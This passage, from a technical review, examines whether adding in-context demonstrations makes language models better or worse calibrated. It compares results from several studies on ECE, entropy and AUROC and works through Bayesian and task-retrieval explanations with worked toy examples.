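Underconfidence is a plausible explanation. If tuning raises confidence, it will increase the calibration error of an overconfident model and reduce that of an underconfident one. For example, a base model with 93% accuracy and 80% mean confidence has a signed gap of −0.13. If tuning raises its confidence to 95% without changing its accuracy, the gap shrinks to +0.02. But the bound shows underconfidence only for LLaMA-30B with one demonstration, so confirming this explanation would require the signed gaps of the smaller base models and their tuned versions.

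The appendix likely has another copying error. Its CB accuracies for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, are identical to its accuracies for LLaMA-7B on RTE, a different inference task. SST-2 is therefore the safer comparison between base and tuned models, and tuning helped on that task.

These models date from 2023, and their results may not carry over to current ones. Dhar and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with measurements from October 2026 on models including Qwen 3.5-9B, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

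## Evidence that more demonstrations leave calibration steady or improve it

In some experiments, the first few demonstrations do not make calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that it improved from zero to five demonstrations, and Dhar and colleagues found that average calibration error barely changed while accuracy rose. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used up to 256 demonstrations and found that models usually became more accurate and less uncertain. These results conflict with the curves from Zhang and colleagues less than they seem to, because the experiments covered different shot counts and measured different things.

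### Zero and five demonstrations on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, using lettered answer options. Calibration was typically good with no demonstrations and better with five, which came from the same task as the question. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. The paper reports the comparison between zero and five demonstrations only in a chart, which shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

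The comparison has only two shot counts, so it can't rule out a rise and fall in calibration error between them. In the invented film-review example from the previous section, an experimenter who tested only zero and eight demonstrations would see ECE fall slightly and miss the peak at one. Zhang and colleagues report the worsening at fewer than three demonstrations, the range this comparison skips.

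The calibration curves also combine all the BIG-Bench tasks, so overconfidence on some tasks can cancel underconfidence on others. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues show fairly bad calibration on some individual tasks with many questions. Five demonstrations may therefore help less on a particular task than on the whole collection.

Demonstrations also failed to correct a bias against "none of the above." When this option replaced the last one, even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. The problem persisted with five demonstrations, and twenty didn't improve performance either. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, "none of the above" would have been the correct answer in about five of those twenty demonstrations, so the prompt gave the model evidence of how often the option was right.

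### Better calibration without better ranking

In a second set of experiments, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they gave it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they call P(True), as its confidence. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and Python programming.

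P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 with no demonstrations of this judging task, but it was much better calibrated with twenty. More demonstrations seemed to help mainly with calibration and less with AUROC, which measures ranking.

Some of the results labelled "zero-shot" come from a prompt that contained six worked examples, three with true answers and three with false ones. The same six were used for every task, and they resembled arithmetic, trivia and fill-in-the-blank questions. The twenty-shot prompt used demonstrations from the task itself, so the two prompts differ in both the number of demonstrations and their relevance.

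Twenty randomly chosen demonstrations from a task also show roughly how often answers to it are right, and this alone could improve calibration without improving AUROC. In an invented example with 100 answers, 30 of them right, the second prompt divides the odds of "true" by 3.5 for every answer.

| Answers | Right | Accuracy | P(True), general prompt | P(True), task demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
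| 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.01, but AUROC stays at 0.62 because the answers keep the same order. Kadavath and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could use twenty demonstrations from the task with equal numbers of true and false answers, whatever the model's real accuracy. If calibration improved much less, the share of true answers in the prompt would explain most of the original improvement.

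The benefit of twenty demonstrations also depended on the task and the model. For programming and school mathematics, the fixed six-example prompt seemed better than twenty demonstrations for selecting answers likely to be right, possibly because answers to these tasks are long. Good calibration is also not very informative for the smallest models on the hardest tasks, because they got almost every question wrong and could be well calibrated just by giving a P(True) near zero.

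Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in an appendix to their work on fact-and-reflection prompting. When they added demonstrations to an ordinary question-answering prompt for GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ECE fell, but MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, did not.

Their explanation is that demonstrations make the model more reliable on questions it can answer, and may also raise its confidence on questions it can't. This would fit the following invented figures:

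| | Few demonstrations | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence on right answers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Signed gap | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| MacroCE | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Average confidence is now closer to accuracy, but each remaining mistake has higher confidence than before. That would be bad for someone who relies on low confidence to catch mistakes.

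However, the same pattern would appear if accuracy rose while the model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stayed the same. Reporting mean confidence on wrong answers at each shot count would distinguish the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility.

The test sets were also small, with 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 100 factual questions from WebQuestions. With ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.08 on the first set and 0.12 on the second from sampling noise alone. The ordinary prompt had an ECE of 0.255 using token probabilities before any change in shot count, so a large improvement would be distinguishable from noise, but a small one would not. The MacroCE result needs more caution because of the impossible values mentioned earlier.

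### Rising accuracy and nearly flat calibration error

More recently, Dhar and colleagues measured calibration on a larger set of eight classification tasks, including medical questions, toxic comments and decisions about software tools. They described the allowed labels in every prompt and normalised confidence over them. For Phi-4-mini, average ECE improved only slightly with more demonstrations, although accuracy typically rose.

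Across Phi-4-mini, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-9B together, average ECE was 0.190 for 3 to 10 demonstrations and 0.181 for 5 to 15. Because the ranges overlap, these averages understate the difference between short and long prompts, but the drop of 0.009 is small compared with the remaining error.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that extra demonstrations mainly improve accuracy and do little to align confidence with correctness. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If adding demonstrations raises such a model's accuracy but leaves its ECE flat, its average confidence must have risen by the same amount as its accuracy, leaving it as overconfident as before.

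Their comparison of random and similar demonstrations for Phi-4-mini, mentioned earlier, also shows how closely ECE can follow accuracy. The table gives the change on each task when similar demonstrations replaced random ones.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifying harmful prompts) | +0.288 | −0.216 |
| Massive Intent (identifying what a user wants) | +0.245 | −0.105 |
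| MetaTool (choosing a tool) | +0.226 | −0.136 |
| WikiToxic (spotting toxic comments) | +0.058 | −0.040 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | +0.046 | −0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +0.009 | −0.035 |
| When2Call (deciding whether to call a tool) | +0.007 | −0.033 |
| Amazon Counterfactual (spotting hypothetical statements) | −0.014 | +0.018 |
| Average | +0.108 | −0.074 |

On five of the eight tasks, ECE fell by no more than accuracy rose. On the one task where accuracy fell, ECE rose. An overconfident model would show much the same pattern if its confidence stayed the same. ECE fell by clearly more than accuracy rose only on CommonsenseQA and When2Call, which suggests that similar demonstrations reduced overconfidence on those two tasks. These results come from changing which demonstrations were in the prompt, not how many, but changes in ECE can be compared with changes in accuracy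 in the same way when the number of demonstrations varies.

The average also hides differences between tasks. On When2Call, Dhar and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini's ECE got worse with more demonstrations while its accuracy was stable. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. A model that gave each of the three options a probability of one third would score 0.667. Phi-4-mini was right more than half the time but scored worse than this, at 0.814 with random demonstrations and 0.763 with similar ones, which may explain why its ECE got worse.

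On a three-option question, a right answer cannot score worse than 0.667 in this version. The excess must therefore come from high probabilities on wrong answers, so the model was probably overconfident. If its ECE then rose without a change in accuracy, the likely reason is that extra demonstrations made it more confident.

On WikiToxic, ECE moved up and down at the highest shot counts, though some of this may be noise. In the main results for this task, ECE had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across ten runs, so their average has a standard error of about 0.01. Two such averages can easily differ by 0.02 by chance. If the curve by shot count also used ten runs, only larger jumps would need an explanation.

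### Entropy with hundreds of demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested much higher shot counts. Their main experiments used three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. They used up to 128 demonstrations for the easier tasks, which were AGNews, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. They used up to 240 for the harder tasks, which were logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In each puzzle, the model must work out the order of three, five or seven objects from a list of clues.

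For each test question, they sampled six sets of demonstrations, combined the resulting answer probabilities into one distribution and calculated its entropy.

On the easier tasks, the first few demonstrations lowered entropy quickly, and later ones lowered it little further. With 128 demonstrations instead of 4, Llama-3.1-8B had lower entropy on 90.8% of AGNews questions, and accuracy changes on those questions raised its score by 15.8 percentage points. Entropy rose on 8.65% of the questions, where accuracy changes lowered the score by 0.4 points.

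The logic puzzles took more demonstrations to show improvement. Wang and colleagues write that initial examples had little effect until the number exceeded several hundred, but their runs used at most 240 and showed gains with fewer. On puzzles with seven objects, questions with reduced entropy raised Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points with 80 demonstrations and 12.0 points with 120.

A longer prompt alone doesn't seem to produce this effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated the same 4 or 10 examples to fill a longer prompt, Llama's answers did not become more certain the way they did with distinct examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that a longer final prompt did not always lower ECE, although their extra text was the model's own reasoning.

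The pattern also does not always hold. Qwen1.5-7B had higher entropy with 32 demonstrations than with 4 on 76.4% of CommonsenseQA questions, and accuracy changes on those questions lowered its score by 14.4 points. It became both less certain and less accurate, so its calibration might not have changed.

With 240 demonstrations, Mistral's entropy on the seven-object puzzles was lower on 96.5% of questions, while the listed change in accuracy is zero. This would be a clear case of confidence rising without a gain in accuracy, but the accuracy entry may be wrong. The accuracy changes for this task are zero at every number of demonstrations, and the same group of tables contains impossible values. For Mistral on three-object puzzles with 80 demonstrations, the shares of questions with lower and higher entropy are 79.3% and 44.4%, which add up to more than 100%.

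Wang and colleagues also measured how well entropy predicts which answers are right, using AUROC. They describe the values as high with minimal fluctuations, but some of them improve a great deal:

| Model and task | AUROC, 1 demonstration | AUROC, 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AGNews | 0.686 | 0.837 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.563 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
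| Mistral-7B-v0.2, SST-2 | 0.714 | 0.871 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, CommonsenseQA | 0.739 | 0.728 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.768 | 0.770 |

With one demonstration, entropy identified Llama's mistakes on CommonsenseQA little better than chance, but with 128 it did so fairly well. This is better evidence that demonstrations help than the fall in entropy, because it depends on which answers were right. In the self-evaluation results, by contrast, demonstrations did little for ranking. The two experiments used different sources of confidence, so demonstrations may improve a model's answer probabilities without improving its judgements of finished answers in the same way.

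On the logic puzzles, AUROC was usually above 0.9 from the start. Llama's was 0.997 on seven-object puzzles with four demonstrations, so entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. That would be remarkable for a small model on a task that is hard for it, so the result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

### What low entropy implies about confidence

Neither entropy nor AUROC measures calibration. A model could become more accurate, less uncertain and better at ranking its answers while its confidence moved further above its accuracy.

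But entropy does limit how low confidence can be. If a distribution has entropy H, measured with natural logarithms, its largest probability c satisfies

$$
c \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{H}{2\ln 2}
$$

With two labels, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of ln 2 (about 0.693), and the formula gives exactly 0.5. This lower bound holds for any number of labels. Because it is linear in H, it also holds for averages, so mean entropy gives a lower bound on mean confidence. Subtracting accuracy gives a lower bound on the signed gap.

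Wang and colleagues report entropy and accuracy by shot count for two larger instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to their results.

| Model and task | Shot count | Entropy | Accuracy | Lowest possible mean confidence | Lowest possible signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, AGNews | 2 | 0.220 | 0.889 | 0.841 | −0.048 |
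| | 4 | 0.171 | 0.868 | 0.877 | +0.009 |
| | 16 | 0.099 | 0.895 | 0.929 | +0.034 |
| | 128 | 0.049 | 0.928 | 0.965 | +0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, five-object puzzles | 1 | 0.345 | 0.624 | 0.751 | +0.127 |
| | 40 | 0.257 | 0.684 | 0.815 | +0.131 |
| | 240 | 0.245 | 0.728 | 0.823 | +0.095 |

Qwen2.5-32B was overconfident on AGNews by at least 0.037 with 128 demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-14B was overconfident on the puzzles by at least 0.095 with 240. Neither model was well calibrated at its highest shot count, despite higher accuracy and lower entropy. These figures are lower bounds, so they don't show whether overconfidence grew or shrank as demonstrations were added.

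Lower entropy does not always mean higher reliability. When the number of demonstrations on AGNews rose from two to four, the model became more certain, with entropy falling from 0.220 to 0.171, but its accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.868.

The calculation depends on how the experimenters recorded the probabilities, and they don't state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are the cautious choice, because base 2 would make the minimum confidence higher. Combining six demonstration sets doesn't weaken the result. The top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the top probabilities, so single prompts would be at least as confident on average.

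The temperature setting is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the logits by 0.7, and this makes probabilities more extreme. With two options, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.88. If they applied this before recording the probabilities, some of the overconfidence comes from the setting rather than from the model or the demonstrations.

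The entropy curve alone can't show whether the fall in uncertainty was justified. A more direct check would be to plot the average log loss, −ln P(correct answer), alongside the average entropy at each shot count. The two averages are equal if the model's probabilities for all labels are calibrated. If the model is overconfident, the average loss is higher than the average entropy, because confident mistakes add large losses.

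### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy mainly to lower "epistemic" uncertainty, which they describe as a lack of task knowledge. They split total entropy into two parts:

$$
\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H(p_l)}_{\text{within prompts}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H(p_l)}_{\text{between prompts}}
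$$

pₗ is the model's answer distribution with demonstration set l, L is the number of sets, and p̄ is the average distribution. The first part measures how uncertain the model is with any one prompt, and the second measures how much its answers depend on which demonstrations it receives.

For example, if two prompts each give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, all the uncertainty is within prompts. If one prompt gives 1 and 0 and the other gives 0 and 1, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, but all the uncertainty is between prompts.

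Wang and colleagues call the within-prompt part epistemic and the between-prompt part aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the data. Work on Bayesian neural networks usually reverses these labels, calling the average entropy within each possible model aleatoric and the disagreement between possible models epistemic, because more data would resolve that disagreement. Wang and colleagues follow an earlier framework for few-shot prompts, which treats the choice of demonstrations as part of the data.

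The measurement shows that the model's distribution with a single prompt has become more concentrated, which could happen whether or not the model has learned anything about the task. Calling this "lower epistemic uncertainty" suggests to readers that it has learned something.

The larger models also don't all support the claim that this part drives the fall:

| Model and task | Shot counts | Change within prompts | Change between prompts |
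|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AGNews | 2 to 256 | −0.031 | −0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AGNews | 2 to 128 | −0.133 | −0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, five-object puzzles | 1 to 240 | −0.105 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five-object puzzles | 1 to 120 | −0.039 | −0.112 |

In two of the four cases, most of the fall came from closer agreement between prompts. Closer agreement is useful because the answer depends less on which demonstrations the user chooses. But prompts can agree on a wrong answer, so it isn't evidence of calibration either.

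### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Shot counts | Main measure | Result with more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA and tuned versions | 0 to 8 | ECE | Rises then falls, stays up or falls at once, depending on the task |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base models, 800 million to 52 billion parameters | 0 and 5 | ECE | Falls |
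| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 | Varied | ECE and MacroCE | ECE falls, MacroCE doesn't |
| Dhar and colleagues | Phi-4-mini and other recent models | 3 to 15 in the published averages | Smooth ECE | Falls slightly on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen | 1 to 256 | Entropy and AUROC | Entropy usually falls, AUROC is steady or rises |

The choice of measure is the explanation with the most direct support. Zhao and colleagues applied two measures to the same experiment and got different trends. Kadavath and colleagues found the same kind of difference between calibration and AUROC. Two researchers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether demonstrations helped the same model, without either making a mistake.

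Differences in the number of demonstrations tested explain some of the remaining conflict. If ECE peaks at one or two demonstrations, neither a comparison of zero with five nor an average that starts at three will show the peak, so the results for film reviews and for BIG-Bench can both be correct. The CommonsenseQA result is harder to reconcile, because Zhang and colleagues found that ECE rose and did not come back down. But their demonstrations for reasoning tasks included written explanations, while the BIG-Bench prompts asked only for a letter.

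Answer format probably matters too. Kadavath and colleagues found that lettered options improved calibration, but they don't say whether the format changed the effect of adding demonstrations. When the prompt already lists the options, the model has less to learn from the first demonstration about the form of the answer, so raw label probabilities should jump less from zero demonstrations to one. To test this, researchers would need to run the same questions at each shot count with and without a list of options.

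The evidence on model size is weaker. The four models that Kadavath and colleagues tested shared an architecture and training setup, and the larger ones were better calibrated. This shows that size affects the level of calibration error, but not that it determines whether error rises or falls as demonstrations are added. Wang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but their larger ones were instruction-tuned and from a newer generation, so size wasn't the only difference.

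None of the five papers tests how much the effect of demonstrations on calibration depends on zero-shot accuracy. A model near chance can start with a low ECE, which leaves room for it to rise. A model that already does the task fairly well, as the larger models did on many BIG-Bench questions, has less to gain from the first demonstration, so its confidence needs to change less to match its accuracy. If this is right, grouping tasks by zero-shot accuracy should show that ECE changes most over the first few demonstrations when the model starts near chance.

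Whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident may matter even more. When accuracy rises more than confidence, ECE rises for an underconfident model and falls for an overconfident one. This would explain why ECE rose at first for LLaMA on film reviews, where its error with one demonstration was mostly underconfidence, and fell for GPT-3, which was generally overconfident. The published figures are consistent with this explanation, but to test it, researchers would have to report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at every shot count, using the same questions and answer format.

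## Task identification as an explanation

Demonstrations may help a model mainly by showing it which task to perform. LLaMA's training data presumably included many film reviews, so a single labelled review could be enough for the model to recognise that the task is to classify the review's sentiment. If so, accuracy rises as soon as the model recognises the task. Confidence also depends on how sure the model is of the task and how well calibrated it is at that task, so accuracy and confidence can rise by different amounts.

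### Weighing possible tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this idea out mathematically. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts biographies well has to infer from the opening words that it is reading one. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian fits enough of this pattern for the model to complete a line about Marie Curie, even though the prompt isn't a biography.

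In a simplified form that ignores what the question itself reveals about the task, the model's probability for an answer y to a question x is

$$
P(y \mid x, D_k) = \sum_t P(t \mid D_k)\, P(y \mid x, t), \qquad
P(t \mid D_k) \propto P(t) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i, y_i \mid t)
$$

where Dₖ is the set of k demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ) and t runs over the possible tasks. The model averages the answers it would give under each task, weighted by how probable the task is. Each weight starts at P(t), which reflects how common the task was in training, and every demonstration multiplies it by the probability of that demonstration under the task.

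Suppose two tasks, A and B, are equally likely at first, and each demonstration is three times as probable under A as under B. The odds in favour of A are then 3 to 1 after one demonstration, 9 to 1 after two and 81 to 1 after four. As probabilities, these are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.988.

Xie and colleagues prove that if the tasks are different enough, the weight on every task except the intended one shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. This requires each demonstration to provide more evidence about the task than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations remove. For example, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a real biography. Longer demonstrations help because both their inputs and their labels provide evidence.

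The proof shows only that the top-ranked answer converges to the most likely label under the intended task, not that the model gives that answer the correct probability. One of its assumptions allows prompts to differ from training text at the start of each example, but by too little to change which label ranks first. A difference that small could still change the model's confidence.

The proof also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. Xie and colleagues trained small models on synthetic documents built from hidden patterns, and their accuracy improved with the number and length of the examples. This result shows that the mechanism can arise from predicting text, but it does not show that large models trained on ordinary text rely on it.

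Some evidence from a large model fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the internal vector from which LLaMA-30B computes its next-token scores. On AGNews, the length rose from 78.8 with no demonstrations to 92.3 with one, and was still 92.2 with eight. This pattern would be expected if one demonstration is usually enough for the model to identify the task. But it could also occur if the first demonstration only showed the model which words to answer with.

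*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to the framework behind the reversed uncertainty labels that Wang and colleagues use, because demonstrations can reduce uncertainty about which task applies.

### A Bayesian model on a single benchmark

A model that followed these formulas exactly, with the right prior and the right probabilities for each task, would be calibrated at every shot count when averaged over the tasks in its prior, because its confidence would equal the probability of being right given the prompt. It could still be miscalibrated on a benchmark, which usually contains only one task.

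In the example of tasks A and B, suppose that every line of a task-A document has the layout used in the prompt, and one in three lines of a task-B document does. This produces the ratio of 3. Suppose also that the two tasks give opposite answers to each test question. Across both kinds of document, a prompt with one such demonstration comes from A three times out of four, so a confidence of 0.75 is exactly right. But on a benchmark made up entirely of task A, the same model gives these results:

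| Shot count | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

ECE rises and then falls, even though the model handles the evidence perfectly. Accuracy jumps as soon as A is even slightly ahead, because only the top-ranked answer counts, while confidence rises more slowly as evidence accumulates.

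The film-review curve from Zhang and colleagues has this shape, and its error with one demonstration was mostly underconfidence, as it is here. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found a similar lag on the same dataset with Falcon, another family of open models. Accuracy levelled off quickly, while the log likelihood of the correct labels kept rising and entropy kept falling. They did not measure calibration error, but the result shows that a model's probabilities can keep improving after its accuracy stops improving.

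### How recognising a task can expose overconfidence

The same example cannot explain the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found on reasoning tasks. A different toy model, also invented, can. Suppose a model handles a share π of the questions as the intended task, with accuracy a and confidence c. On the rest it guesses among C options, with confidence 1/C. Then

$$
\text{accuracy} = \pi a + \frac{1 - \pi}{C}, \qquad \text{ECE} = \pi\,|c - a|
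$$

The guesses add nothing to ECE, because their confidence matches their accuracy. With five options, an accuracy of 0.65 on the task and a confidence of 0.90, the results are:

| Share handled as the intended task (π) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

If demonstrations raise π, accuracy and ECE rise together, even though the demonstrations have not made the model more overconfident at the task. Its confidence on the task was 0.25 too high from the start, but with few demonstrations it seldom attempted the task, so the error had little effect on ECE.

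The toy model predicts that, if a and c stay fixed, ECE divided by the amount by which accuracy exceeds chance is the same at every shot count. In the table this ratio is always 0.56. For LLaMA-30B on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, published figures from Zhang and colleagues give ratios between 0.53 and 0.71 with one to eight demonstrations, but only 0.31 with none. LLaMA-30B was less overconfident without demonstrations than the toy model implies, possibly because the written explanations in the demonstrations could have raised its confidence at the task itself.

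For ECE to fall again while π is rising, the gap between c and a has to shrink by a larger factor than π grows. If π rises from 0.6 to 1, for example, the gap must drop from 0.25 to less than 0.15. Either accuracy on the task has to rise or confidence on it has to fall. If accuracy on the task rose to 0.80 and confidence stayed at 0.90, ECE would be 0.10.

To become more accurate at a task it already knows, a model would have to learn from the demonstrations, not just identify the task. Kossen and colleagues showed that models can do some of this learning. They asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task whose answers could not have been in the training data. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and LLaMA-2 improved as it saw more demonstrations.

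### Retrieving the wrong task first

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) combine recognition and learning in one model, calling them task retrieval and task learning. Each task is a linear function, in which the label is a weighted sum of the input's features. The training data contain groups of similar tasks, and each group has its own typical inputs and weights.

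Given some demonstrations, the best possible predictor makes two adjustments. It changes how probable each group is, and it moves the centre of each group towards the function that fits the demonstrations. Its prediction for an input x is

$$
\hat{y} = x \cdot \sum_m \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m
$$

where π̃ₘ is the updated probability of group m and w̃ₘ is its updated centre. If the tasks within each group are nearly alike, the probabilities change first, and the centres move appreciably only after many more demonstrations.

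This can go wrong when the inputs resemble those of another group. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, then an English question about the colour of bananas. Instead of translating the second question, the model answered it, replying in Korean that bananas are yellow.

Lin and Lee prove that, as demonstrations are added, error can rise before it falls, which they call early ascent. The main conditions of their theorem are that the most misleading group's function gives a larger error than the model makes with no demonstrations, and that the tasks within each group are similar enough. In one of their simulations, the wrong group gained probability up to 32 demonstrations, and the error fell only after that.

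They offer this as an explanation for GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the distracting structure of the prompt. The LAMBADA scores alone do not show which explanation is correct.

In the theorem, early ascent is a rise in what Lin and Lee call risk, the squared distance between a predicted number and the true one, not in ECE. The prediction comes with no confidence, so the theorem does not establish how calibration changes. The measured curves also lack the drop in accuracy that one would expect if most prompts led to the wrong task. LLaMA-30B was more accurate with one demonstration than with none on all eight tasks in the main results of Zhang and colleagues.

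Retrieving the wrong task could still produce a hump in ECE if it happened on only some prompts. In a hypothetical example, the model has a confidence of 0.9 whenever it retrieves a task. Its accuracy is 90% when it retrieves the intended task and 10% when it retrieves a different one.

| Shot count | Share of prompts with the wrong task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No task settled | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
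| 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises throughout, while ECE rises and then falls. But the rise in ECE comes from overconfidence, so it doesn't match the film reviews. OpenBookQA is a better candidate, because LLaMA-30B was overconfident on it and its ECE rose from 0.036 with no demonstrations to 0.255 with two, then fell to 0.191 with eight. The model's wrong answers would help test this explanation, because a model that had retrieved another task should give answers that are correct for that task.

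Lin and Lee found such answers when they gave GPT-4 demonstrations of an altered form of addition. With two demonstrations, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum on 66.1% of questions and the altered one on 4.1%. With sixteen, the figures were 14.9% and 83.2%. Accuracy on the altered task never fell, since it had started at zero. If GPT-4 was highly confident in the ordinary sums, its calibration on the altered task must have been very poor at two demonstrations and much better at sixteen. Lin and Lee report only error rates, so this is a guess.

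### Tests of the Bayesian account

If demonstrations are independent examples of one task, their order should not matter, because the formula only multiplies their probabilities together. Reordering them changes GPT-3's accuracy a lot, so GPT-3 cannot be doing exact updating of this simple kind. The full account from Xie and colleagues allows order to matter, because neighbouring examples can affect each other, and order also mattered for the small models they trained.

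Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a weaker requirement, the martingale property:

$$
P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{n+j} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } j \ge 1
$$

Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. If it generates that toss itself, adds it to the list and predicts again, its new probability will be higher or lower than 0.6 depending on what it generated. Averaged over many repetitions, the new probability must still be 0.6, because tosses the model generated carry no new information about the coin. Any steady drift means that the model is not updating as a Bayesian would.

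Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Given 50 real coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

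This is limited evidence about calibration, because ECE depends on a single prediction after real demonstrations, which could be sound even if long runs of data the model generates are not. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate over such runs. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100.

Passing the test would not establish calibration either. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 whatever it has seen satisfies the martingale property, but on a fair coin it would be right only half the time.

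Kossen and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary use, changing the labels in demonstrations for tasks such as sentiment and news classification. Random labels lowered the probability of the correct answers and raised entropy in most cases where the model could do the task at all. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which noisy labels are evidence of a noisy task.

Results with consistently swapped labels, such as "positive" for negative reviews and the reverse, are harder to reconcile with task identification. The models learned to predict the swapped labels better than chance, but their entropy levelled off at a higher value than with ordinary labels. For LLaMA-2-70B on AGNews, the difference at the longest prompts was 1.00 nats, and the maximum entropy for four labels is 1.39 nats. A Bayesian model should overcome its preference for the ordinary task quickly. Even if it began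 with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the swapped task, demonstrations that were each three times as likely under that task would make it the more probable one after seven and nearly certain after fourteen.

Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They showed models equal numbers of ordinary and swapped labels in different orders and found that later demonstrations had more influence. Giving earlier demonstrations less weight in this way limits how confident a model can become. If each demonstration had half the weight of the one after it, the total evidence could never exceed that of two full demonstrations, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of the right task could then never rise above 0.90, so the model would stay underconfident on an easy task even with hundreds of demonstrations.

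Giving more weight to recent examples can be Bayesian if the prior allows the task to change partway through a text, as topics do in ordinary documents. So the result rules out only Bayesian models in which the task is fixed for the whole prompt.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued the dispute in *From Drift to Coherence*, running the martingale test on multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses. They had an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same CommonsenseQA question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the context with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift.

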